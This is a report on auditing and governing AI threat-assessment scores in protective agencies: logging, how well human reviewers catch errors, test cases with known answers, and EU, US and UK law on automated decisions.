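### What language models add to the problem

An auditor can rerun an old points-based form and get the same total. A language model may give a different answer to the same question. ChatGPT-4o, for example, found two, three or four warning behaviours in the same man across runs. The agency therefore has to store the exact output the analyst saw. It should also keep every discarded run, since otherwise someone could rerun a case until the score suited them and save only the last one. Brandes accepts that some decisions can't be repeated, provided the record states this and explains why.

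An outside supplier may update a model without announcing it or changing its name, so a score of 70 in March may mean something else in April. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with EU AI rules, treats logs with no usable link to the system version as a defect in their own right. Recording the version helps only if the supplier discloses it. An agency can also check for unannounced changes by rescoring the same 50 closed files every week. If their average score jumps from 41 to 48 from one week to the next, something has changed.

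*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, developed with a bank, for recruitment software that uses another company's model to score applicants. It warns that developers who build on such a model may be unable to get the technical information they need to show that their system meets the rules, which also makes oversight harder for the organisation using the system. A protective agency has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can require notice of updates, access to old versions and help with investigations.

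Each factual sentence in a summary needs a link to the message it is based on, and the agency has to keep that message. The trail should also list material that the software retrieved but left out. In Garrity's case, an auditor would see that the summary omitted the words "with everyone else you put out of work", which made a probable protest read as a planned confrontation. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a log this detailed, which records every prompt, retrieval, model call, finding, human decision and refused request for access.

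*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. These traces can help an investigator find where a summary went wrong. But they are also generated text and may not describe what produced the score, so an auditor should treat them as leads to check against the sources.

### Why the agreement rate is a poor measure

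An agency can use these records to test whether its reviewers catch errors. Many organisations start by measuring how often people agree with the software, and VioGén became notorious for a rate of about 95%. A hypothetical example shows how little an agency can learn from that rate.

Two teams each review 1,000 outputs that label a case "urgent" or "not urgent". The software is wrong in 80 of them, and each team overrides it 50 times.

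| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 95% | 95% |
| Overrides that fall on wrong outputs | 40 | 4 |
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 5% |
| Correct outputs needlessly overridden | 10 of 920 (1.1%) | 46 of 920 (5%) |
| Errors left after review | 50 | 122 |

Team A removes 40 errors and adds 10. Team B overrides 5% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones, as would happen if it picked files at random. Team B leaves more errors than the 80 the software would have made alone.

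In general, let *n* be the number of reviews, *w* the number of wrong outputs, *o* the number of overrides and *c* the number of overrides that fall on wrong outputs. Then:

- agreement = 1 − *o*/*n*
- share of errors caught = *c*/*w*
- share of correct outputs needlessly overridden = (*o* − *c*)/(*n* − *w*)
- errors left after review = (*w* − *c*) + (*o* − *c*) = *w* + *o* − 2*c*

The formula for agreement doesn't contain *c*, so agreement can't show whether people override the right cases. The last formula implies that review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

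These totals count all errors equally, which would be a serious mistake in protective work. Suppose 72 of the 80 errors are false alarms and 8 are missed cases. Team A could catch 40 false alarms and none of the missed cases and still score 50%. The agency should calculate the measures separately for scores that were too high and too low, which it can do only if analysts also review files below the threshold.

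The agency should also compare error rates across groups of people assessed. Suppose 200 of Team A's 1,000 files concern people with psychiatric records. The software is wrong in 20 of those files (10%) and in 60 of the other 800 (7.5%). Reviewers catch 4 errors in the first group and 36 in the second, which leaves error rates of 8% and 3%, not counting correct results that reviewers wrongly overrode. Human review has reduced errors in both groups but widened the gap between them from 2.5 to 5 percentage points. Because the first group had only 20 errors, the agency should check for the same pattern in another period before drawing firm conclusions, but it can read the 16 files with missed errors right away.

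Review time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short to be real. An analyst who accepts a summary with 20 factual statements after 30 seconds has not checked it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she did, since she may have left the file open while doing something else. A list of the messages she opened is better evidence. Comparing the time spent on reviews that caught errors with the time spent on those that missed them can show whether the workload is to blame.

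### Test cases with known answers

The calculation assumes that someone knows which 80 outputs were wrong. One way to know is to plant errors deliberately. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes how airports do this. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional threat items to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. This keeps screeners alert when real threats are rare, and it also produces a count of the planted items they catch.

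A protective agency could do the same with closed files, changing the names and planting one error in some of them, such as adding another man's posts or deleting a visit. Some of the errors should make the score too low. Many files should have no error, because otherwise an analyst who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

In *Human review*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office suggests a harsher variation in which the tester gives deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. This can show whether the reviewer has a reason for disagreeing or gives way under pressure.

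A modest number of tests can identify a team that performs badly, but it can't rank individual analysts. If a team's reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 66%, which is enough to rule out Team B's 5%. An analyst who sees only five test files a year could easily score 20% or 80% by luck.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regularly planting anomalies and measuring accuracy and speed each time, but only where this won't harm individuals or the operators' performance. Somebody has to remove each test file before it triggers an interview or enters a permanent database. The results cover only the kinds of error the testers thought of, and analysts may try harder than usual if they suspect a test.

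### When nobody learns the true outcome

The outcome of most real cases is never known, so an agency should not count a file as a false alarm just because no attack followed. But many errors in a threat file don't depend on what happens later, such as wrongly attributing the posts about the rifle to Garrity or leaving his visit out of the summary. When the agency measures errors, it can count mistaken identities, misquotations, missing records and unsupported statements, without judging whether the prediction was right.

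To check the analyst's judgement, a panel of two experienced assessors can read a sample of files without seeing the score or the analyst's conclusion. Their verdict is the best available standard, but they may share the analyst's blind spots, so the agency should call the result "agreement with the panel" rather than "accuracy".

Some files will remain unsettled, and the agency should report them as such. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) classifies a claim about an AI system as supported, contradicted or undecidable. If the claim is undecidable, the auditor names the missing record. Suppose a panel finds that 18 of 50 overrides were right and 12 were wrong, and can't decide about the other 20. The share that were right is then between 36% and 76%. Review reduces errors only if that share is above half, so the agency doesn't know whether its reviewers are helping. Leaving out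 the 20 undecided files would give 60%, which would make review look helpful without enough evidence.

### Tampering and missing entries

After an attack, an official may be tempted to alter the record to make it look better. Engineers make this detectable by linking entries in a hash chain. Software calculates a short fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next one. If someone later edits entry 5, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 6. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so another organisation should regularly receive a copy of the latest one. Analysts correct mistakes by adding a new entry that points to the old one, so Garrity's 87 stays in the log.

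A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that no one can establish that a log is complete without comparing it with an independent record. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one message, but the separate server that issues approvals has none for that message. Each log may be intact, so finding the problem requires comparing them.

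A protective agency has several independent records of this kind. Its mail server can show whether all six of Garrity's emails reached the platform, phone records can confirm the call to the front desk, and the paper visitor log can reveal the visit. Zhao notes that even a complete set of records cannot show what the person who approved an action understood. The audit trail can show that the analyst opened an email, but only her reasons and her results on test cases are evidence that she understood it.

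### What current logging standards cover

In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970, the main international standard for AI logging, had reached its final draft, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. Public consultation on the European standard ran until 20 August, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

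Under the 2025 draft of the international standard, events in routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight trigger a log entry. The contents list of *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, includes triggers for outlying inputs, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and model drift. These triggers would be useful to a protective agency, for example when a model trained on English emails receives a letter in another language.

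The draft is less helpful on human judgement. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists mainly error codes, severity, failed operations, recovery steps, times and user identities as the information to log. A score of 87 for the wrong man produces no error code, because the software has worked as designed. The summary also describes the human-oversight trigger as an intervention by a user or operator. An analyst who accepts a bad score may not have intervened in that sense, so the agency should also log acceptances.

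Other technical work comes closer to recording decisions. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software security organisation, to log who approved certain security-critical AI actions, when, with what parameters and with what result. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites a November 2026 draft internet standard for "decision receipts", which would cover declined actions as well as approved ones. Records of declined actions matter in threat assessment because the decision that later needs explaining is often a decision not to act.

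The same paper concerns "fail-closed" systems, which block a decision when its record is incomplete. This would suit a decision to put someone on a long-term watch list, but it would be dangerous for an urgent warning, because a broken log could stop a guard from learning about a gunman. Urgent decisions should go ahead, with a paper note and an explanation added soon afterward.

### Who reads the record, and how often

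Different readers need different parts of the audit trail. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a reader who receives all of it may understand less, because the relevant facts are harder to find among the rest.

A supervisor should read a sample every week, while analysts still remember the cases. A checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives 10% as an example sampling rate and recommends including different types of outcome. At the Secret Service's rate of about 50 cases a day, that is about 35 files a week, or about six hours' reading at ten minutes each. The EDPS acknowledges that the harm may already have happened by the time a reviewer finds an error, and that people outside the sample get no check. Every detention and every large change to a score should therefore be reviewed, whether or not it is in the sample.

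An internal auditor who doesn't manage the analysts could calculate the error measures each quarter and report them to senior management. An inspector general, an official watchdog with some independence from the agency's leadership, should examine the whole system once a year and after any attack, near miss or wrongful detention. For that review, the inspector general needs the file on how the agency chose its threshold and tested the software. A court needs the complete record of the case before it, in a form a judge can follow. It may also need the system's error rates, but it has no reason to see other people's files.

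How managers use the results will affect the quality of later records. EDPS recommends looking for the underlying causes of failures instead of scapegoating people. If a manager reprimands an analyst for the one override that went wrong, her colleagues will learn to agree with the system.

### The log as a surveillance file

An audit trail this detailed holds a lot of sensitive material about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Garrity's file would contain his emails, his movements and a false link to a rifle. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could interest law enforcement and surveillance programmes, and that leaks could do serious harm. The log also records what the analysts do, including how long they spend on each page.

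This objection justifies limiting what an agency keeps. The agency should not collect new information about a person merely to complete the audit trail, and it should bar investigators from searching the trail for suspects. Access should depend on the reader's role. For example, an auditor who only needs to count overrides does not need to see names. The system should also record each time someone opens a file and why.

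Keeping records for later review conflicts with protecting the privacy of the people assessed. *ComplianceAtlas* checks logs against the six-month minimum in EU law, which is too short for protective work. Garrity's emails alone cover four months, and a complaint or an inquiry may come years later. But keeping everything forever would leave a harmless man with a permanent threat file. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record while the case is open and for a fixed period afterwards, then delete the personal content and keep the version, score, override and result. If the hash chain stores only hashes of the personal material, the agency can delete the material without breaking the chain.

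### Defensive reasons and altered records

People who know that an auditor will read their reasons may write to protect themselves. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who worked with algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues making mass changes to data to meet their targets, then reversing the changes after the audit.

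The survey shows that records can change the behaviour they are supposed to document. We can't tell from it how common evasion would be among threat analysts, because the researchers recruited people with software experience through an online platform, and most had no more than five years in their role. If someone altered data and then changed it back, a tamper-evident log would expose the trick by recording both changes.

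Defensive writing is harder to prevent. Short, specific questions help, such as "Which message did you rely on most?" and "What would change your mind?" Test cases help more, because an analyst can't explain away a planted error that she missed. An agency might also keep test results out of individual pay and promotion decisions, at least until it has enough results to separate skill from luck.

### Secrecy

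Protective agencies have good reasons to keep some records secret. An attacker could use a published threshold to learn how to stay below it, and a case file could expose an informant. But secrecy also hides failure, and insiders who designed a system are poorly placed to judge it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that an unaltered log may still fail to establish the fact that matters legally, so an agency can't answer its critics just by showing that its records are secure.

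Outsiders with security clearance can read records that the public can't. According to VDE's summary, the draft logging standard would allow third parties access if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and later deletion. An agency could also publish yearly totals without revealing any case or threshold: how many files analysts reviewed, what share of planted errors they caught in each direction, how often they overrode the software needlessly, and how many outcomes remained unknown. These totals wouldn't help an attacker much, but would let the public distinguish an agency like Team A from one like Team B.

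## What does the law require, and where does it stop?

The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom appear to have no rules specifically for AI in threat assessment. General laws on AI and personal data apply instead, and the duties they impose depend heavily on who uses the software. A police unit, an intelligence service and a company could use the same platform to assess the same person and have quite different duties.

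### What the EU's AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, regulates a longer list of "high-risk" uses and leaves most others largely unregulated. One of the bans, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025 and covers software that relies solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Act's preamble ties this ban to the presumption of innocence and lists nationality, debt and type of car among the characteristics that should not make someone a suspect.

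The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

Threat assessment fits this distinction badly. EU law defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, including to predict their behaviour, so scoring a person's posts is profiling. A tool that scored people only on the background traits in the TRAP-18, such as a grievance or a mental disorder, would come close to the ban. A tool that also used a verified visit to the target's office would probably fall outside it, because it would no longer rely on profiling alone. The hardest case is a fixated letter-writer who has broken no law, because there is no crime to link the facts to. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

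### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The high-risk list in Annex III of the Act includes software that police, or others acting on their behalf, use to assess the risk of someone offending, where the assessment does not rest solely on profiling. Software that produces threat scores for a police protection unit fits this description. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by calling its scoring platform a triage aid, though a simple transcription tool might be exempt.

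Three articles matter most for human review:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it operated and notice risks.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
- Article 26 covers the organisation using the system. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

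Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but the experiment with disclaimers suggested that being aware of a bias does little to protect against it. An agency could arguably meet the article's wording with a training slide, although a regulator might well want more. These articles do not expressly require analysts to judge a case before seeing the score, or to record why they agreed with it.

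Under the Act, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote facial recognition system before an organisation acts on it, unless national or EU law exempts the police from this step as disproportionate. The Act has no such rule for a score of how likely someone is to commit murder.

A police unit can also take on a manufacturer's duties without intending to. If it instructs a general-purpose chatbot to score people who write to a minister, it changes the software's purpose to a high-risk one and becomes the "provider" under Article 25. It must then meet the requirements for testing, documentation and risk management. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the original supplier to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, unless the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn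 its product into a high-risk system. A unit that ignores that restriction could be responsible for a model it cannot examine.

### Which date applies

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review confirms that law enforcement software falls under Annex III, so Articles 12, 14 and 26 will not bind anyone who uses a police threat score until December 2027.

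Many forces will have longer to comply. If a system is already in use before that date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the language model inside a platform counts as a significant change. A force that buys a platform in November 2027 and makes no significant change to its design could lawfully run it for almost three years without the logging and oversight that the Act will require for a platform bought a month later.

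Some provisions already apply. Besides the Article 5 ban, organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, though the Omnibus makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Under certain conditions, the Omnibus also lets organisations use sensitive data, such as health records, to test systems for bias. An agency could use this provision to check whether its software makes more mistakes about people with psychiatric records, but it would have to show that other data would not be adequate, restrict access and delete the data afterwards.

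### Data protection rules for European police

EU data protection law has bound the police for years, and the AI Act's delay does not affect it. The main instrument is the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which each member state has put into national law.

Article 11 of the directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A national or EU law can authorise such decisions, but must at least give the person a right to human intervention. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes a similar restriction on companies and most other organisations.

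Article 25 requires police systems to log who looked at or disclosed personal data, and when. The logs must make it possible to establish the justification for doing so, but they do not cover how an analyst reached her conclusion.

Articles 6 and 7 are less well known but may do more to prevent errors. Article 7 requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments. This is difficult when a machine summary combines a neighbour's hearsay with a gun licence record in one sentence. Article 6 requires a similar distinction between suspects, convicted people, victims and others, which matters in protective work because most people in the files are not suspected of any crime.

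All these rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. If any human involvement were enough to escape them, an agency could avoid them by employing someone to press "confirm". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has dealt with this problem in two rulings.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman was refused a loan after a bank received her score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete some of that data. The company told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but would not reveal the weight of each factor, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

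In December 2023 the court rejected that argument. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and producing the score was plainly automated profiling. The German court that had referred the case found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that the score itself is an automated decision when the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

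The judges were concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain it. Treating the score as the decision gives SCHUFA that duty.

The ruling concerned credit and the GDPR, so applying it to police threat scores is an inference, but the wording of the police directive is similar. A force could not safely rely on an analyst's formal approval if analysts nearly always followed the score. However, the court set no percentage for how often they may agree with it, so a force with a high agreement rate could still defend itself with evidence that its analysts catch planted errors.

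### Ligue des droits humains: what a human review must contain

The second case concerned an EU directive that requires airlines to send passenger records to a national unit. The unit automatically compares the records with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must review each match individually before passing it on. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, argued that the scheme violated fundamental rights.

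In June 2022 the court upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. One reason was the error rate. In 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of every six people flagged by the automated checks were false matches. The court therefore treated review as essential to keeping the scheme lawful, and set conditions for it:

- States must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, so that they can check whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the automated process discriminated.
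- The units must document their processing so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- Where the human and automated results differ, the authorities must give preference to the human one.
- The person affected must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to challenge a decision, and a court must be able to examine the reasons for it.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weightings without human review. This part of the ruling rests on the directive's wording, which requires criteria fixed in advance, so it does not ban machine learning in all police work. But the judges also reasoned more broadly that if nobody can explain why a program flagged someone, that person may be unable to challenge the result in court. The same concern applies to a language model that produces a threat score, even if the model's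 settings never change.

The ruling comes closer than the AI Act to describing a review that might catch errors. It binds passenger data units rather than protection units, though a national court could apply the same reasoning to other mass screening. It requires review only of the passengers the system flags, not those the system clears, so it does not address missed cases.

### The American "high-impact" test

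US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil liberties, health or public safety. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Biden administration's guidance already used the phrase "principal basis" to define "rights-impacting" AI.

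The memo presumes that certain law enforcement uses are high-impact when they meet this test, including risk assessments of individuals, social media monitoring, facial recognition and the tracking of private vehicles. These uses make up much of what a protective AI platform does. An official can rebut the presumption in writing. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so keeping a human in the loop does not automatically take a system out of the category.

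Much depends on how an agency interprets "principal basis". If FBI staff read every tip and the tip scores only set the order, the bureau could argue that the scores have little influence on its decisions. If nobody reads tips that score below a threshold, the score is practically the only basis for ignoring them. The memo supports counting that as a decision, since its definition of AI risk includes software that "silently declines to take an action". Because the test also covers public safety, it can apply to a missed attacker as well as to a harmless man who is wrongly flagged. The EU's rules on automated decisions, by contrast, protect only the person whose data the software processes.

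Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. Test the system before using it.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review.
3. Monitor its performance and any harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
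7. Take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, but the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The Secret Service's trial of the Sentry app might qualify.

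These are reasonable headings, but agencies decide what goes under them. The memo requires "suitable" oversight without defining it and sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. The FBI's list of AI uses for 2025 showed that impact assessments were unfinished, but it covers the period before the deadline, so it does not show whether the bureau finished them in time.

The memo also applies only to the federal executive branch. It covers the Secret Service and the FBI but not the Capitol Police, who work for Congress, or the state police who guard governors.

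American courts have separate tests for how far officials can rely on a risk score or an anonymous tip. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, but not to make it the determining factor, and required written warnings about the tool's limits. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a young man with a gun did not justify stopping and searching him. The tip described his clothes correctly, but gave police no way to judge whether the claim about the gun was reliable. Neither case involved a threat score, but a score that nobody can explain also gives police no way to judge its reliability.

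### The gaps in the public inventories

M-25-21 requires most agencies to list their AI uses every year and publish a version of the list. FedScoop used these inventories to work out how the FBI's tip scoring operates, so they do have value. They also leave out a lot:

- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to produce one under the memo.
- The memo does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system.
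- Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which could leave out a simple points-based threat form.
- Agencies publish their reasons for waivers and for deciding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, but only "to the extent consistent with law and governmentwide policy".

An inventory entry describes how an agency uses AI, but not how well the AI works. A short list is also ambiguous, as the Secret Service's single entry in the January 2025 inventory could mean that the agency used little AI or that its other uses fell within an exclusion.

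### The separate regime for national security

A national security system is, broadly, a government computer system that is used for intelligence or military work or must stay classified. On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the rules for AI in these systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject and its associated guidance, and directed agencies to adopt AI faster.

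The new memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI use respects civil liberties, and it prohibits unlawful surveillance. It does not list minimum practices for human review. Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a governance policy consistent with M-25-21 to the extent appropriate. A classified annex was due at the same time. Unless that policy becomes public, outsiders can't tell what review an intelligence agency must give a threat score.

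The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. That may prove right, depending on a policy that the memorandum left for others to write. The reference to M-25-21 shows that the White House still regarded the OMB memo as current guidance in June 2026.

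### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK left the EU with similar data protection rules and has since loosened them. The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* defines a police decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This wording has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. On paper, it means police can no longer avoid the definition by having a person simply press "confirm". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

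Before the change, police could take a significant decision by automated means alone only if a law required or authorised it. Now they generally can without such a law, if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Decisions that use sensitive data are still restricted and need the person's explicit consent or legal authority. Sensitive data includes health and political opinions, and a file on someone fixated on a politician will often contain both. In protective work, this restriction may therefore apply more often than the new rule.

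Police don't have to tell the person if secrecy is necessary, for example to prevent a crime or protect national security. In that case they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is sensible in threat cases, because warning a possible attacker could be dangerous. But the review comes after the decision, and the person may never learn that it took place.

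The Act does not specify what makes human involvement meaningful, but ministers can make regulations on this. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology body and the law firm Shoosmiths, concludes that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*, the data protection regulator, the ICO, found that when employers described their recruitment software as decision support, there was often no meaningful human involvement and the tools were in effect making the decisions. The finding concerns hiring rather than threat assessment, but it shows that calling a tool "decision support" is weak evidence that a person makes the decisions.

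The test also covers only decisions that adversely affect the person assessed. If software closes the file of a man who is planning an attack, the decision does not harm him, so the safeguards don't apply.

### Why British police no longer log their reasons

British police systems had to log the justification each time someone looked at or disclosed personal data, as EU law still requires. Magrath's *Data Use and Access Act 2025* gives 20 August 2025 as the date the UK removed this requirement. The logs must still show the date and time and, as far as possible, who looked at the data and who received it.

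The government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* give two reasons. An officer who looks at a record improperly is unlikely to enter an honest justification, and police systems have trouble recording justifications.

The first reason is true but incomplete. A false reason in the log can be useful evidence, because an investigator can compare it with what the officer was working on that day. An honest one can also help. If an analyst opens the file of a second man with the same name, a note that she was checking for mistaken identity explains why, which a timestamp alone does not. The change concerns access to data rather than decisions about people, and ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) describes it only as removing a duty. A protection unit can still record reasons if it wants a usable audit trail.

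### The same order under four tests

In the first version of Neil Garrity's case, the head of the governor's security ordered officers to detain him after reading a briefing based on a score of 87. Suppose a similar order came from an agency covered by each of the laws described here. A human gave the order, but whether the law would treat it as automated varies:

- Under the American memo, the score was clearly a principal basis for the detention, so the system would be high-impact.
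- Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a court would ask whether officials generally draw strongly on the scores they receive. One detention would not settle this.
- Under the UK's police rules, the order might well fail the test of meaningful involvement, because the official did not know where the claim came from and could not have checked it.
- Under the UK's rules for intelligence services, it would almost certainly pass. There, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The official had that opportunity, even though he didn't use it.

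### Three users compared

The table shows which rules bind each kind of user in December 2026, and what is due later.

| | Police protection unit | Intelligence service | Company protecting its chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Article 5 ban and staff training now; high-risk duties from December 2027, or by August 2030 for unchanged older systems | Exempt when it uses a system exclusively for national security | Staff training now, and possibly the Article 5 ban; high-risk duties only for some uses |
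| EU: data protection | Law Enforcement Directive | Mainly national law and the European Convention on Human Rights | GDPR, including the SCHUFA ruling |
| United States | M-25-21 for federal executive agencies; not for Congress's, state or local police | Exempt from the high-impact rules; NSPM-11 applies | Neither memo |
| United Kingdom | Meaningful involvement; access logs without reasons | An opportunity for a human to intervene | Meaningful involvement, under the UK's version of the GDPR |

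The police unit has the most duties, but the boundary between policing and national security can shift. Protecting a head of government is both police work and a matter of national security. In the EU, a system that serves both purposes stays within the AI Act, because the exemption covers only exclusive national security use. In the UK, by contrast, the 2025 Act lets specified police bodies work under the intelligence services' data rules during joint operations, if this is necessary for national security and the Home Secretary approves. A unit that did so would face the test of opportunity, which is much weaker than the test of meaningful involvement. In the United States, the Secret Service is not an intelligence agency, but any AI inside its classified systems would fall outside M-25-21.

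Intelligence services have the fewest published duties in all three places. Constitutions, surveillance statutes and human rights law still apply to them, but none of the AI-specific rules described here requires them to show the public how well their analysts check a score.

A company's legal obligations depend mostly on where it is. In the United States, neither federal memo applies to a corporate team that scores strangers who write to the chief executive. In the EU, the high-risk list covers police work but mostly omits this kind of corporate scoring. The list would apply if the company used AI to monitor its own staff's behaviour, identified people at a distance by their faces, or scored people on behalf of the police. The wording of the Article 5 ban is not limited to police, so a company that predicted crimes from profiling alone would be taking a legal risk.

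The GDPR restricts the company more. The company needs a lawful basis for keeping a file on someone, and stricter conditions apply to data about health, political opinions and criminal offences. If its software automatically puts a shareholder on a list of people to turn away from the annual meeting, and the guards always obey the list, he loses the chance to speak and vote in person. A court could well regard the listing as an automated decision that significantly affects him. If the listing relied on a score from an outside supplier, SCHUFA suggests that he could demand an explanation from the supplier too.

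## Who answers when an assessment is wrong?

An agency can miss someone who goes on to attack, or it can treat a harmless person as dangerous. Usually only the first kind of error becomes public.

### Why missed attacks get more attention

GAO, a Senate committee and an inspector general investigated the Secret Service after the shooting at Butler. The investigators knew who had attacked and when, so they could work backwards through the warnings. In Spain, Stefany González Escarraman's family won a court judgment over a risk rating that was too low.

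When agents question a harmless man at work, there is no attack to investigate. If he never attacks anyone, the agency may credit the interview with preventing it. He may not know that software played a part in the decision to question him, and he may be reluctant to complain about people who already suspect him.

This gives analysts a reason to flag too many people. In the base-rate example, detention made sense only above a 9% chance of danger, because preventing one attack was worth ten wrongful detentions. Suppose an analyst takes the full blame for a missed attack but feels only a hundredth of the harm of a wrongful detention. Her threshold is then 0.01 / (10 + 0.01), or about 0.1%. A flagged person's 1.8% chance of being dangerous is far below the 9% threshold the agency should use, but 18 times her threshold.

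No published study appears to measure this effect in protective work. The nearest evidence concerns judges. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research from several US jurisdictions in which judges often rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant and detained the person instead. A judge can expect headlines if a released defendant goes on to kill someone, but nobody can see how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Green counts these overrides as harmful, although one can't tell from a higher detention rate which detentions were mistakes.

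The pressure to over-flag applies only to files an analyst opens, so it does not help catch cases the software scored too low. An agency could partly correct the imbalance by holding a written inquiry after every wrongful detention, as it would after a near miss.

### Angry but lawful speech

People who criticise officials often and in strong language are likely to be the subject of many false alarms, because they give the software more to score. In 1966, a young man at a political rally in Washington said that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the president. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and called the remark political hyperbole. It took into account that the remark was conditional and that his listeners had laughed.

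A transcript of that speech would include the mentions of the rifle and the president but probably not the laughter. Software that grades wording would likely give it a high threat score.

Analysts can still have good reason to read lawful speech, since a remark that breaks no law may be leakage. The larger risk comes when the agency acts on what they read. Even a polite visit from two agents may persuade a man, and the friends he tells, to stop criticising the governor. Criticism that people withhold leaves no record, so no count of errors includes this harm.

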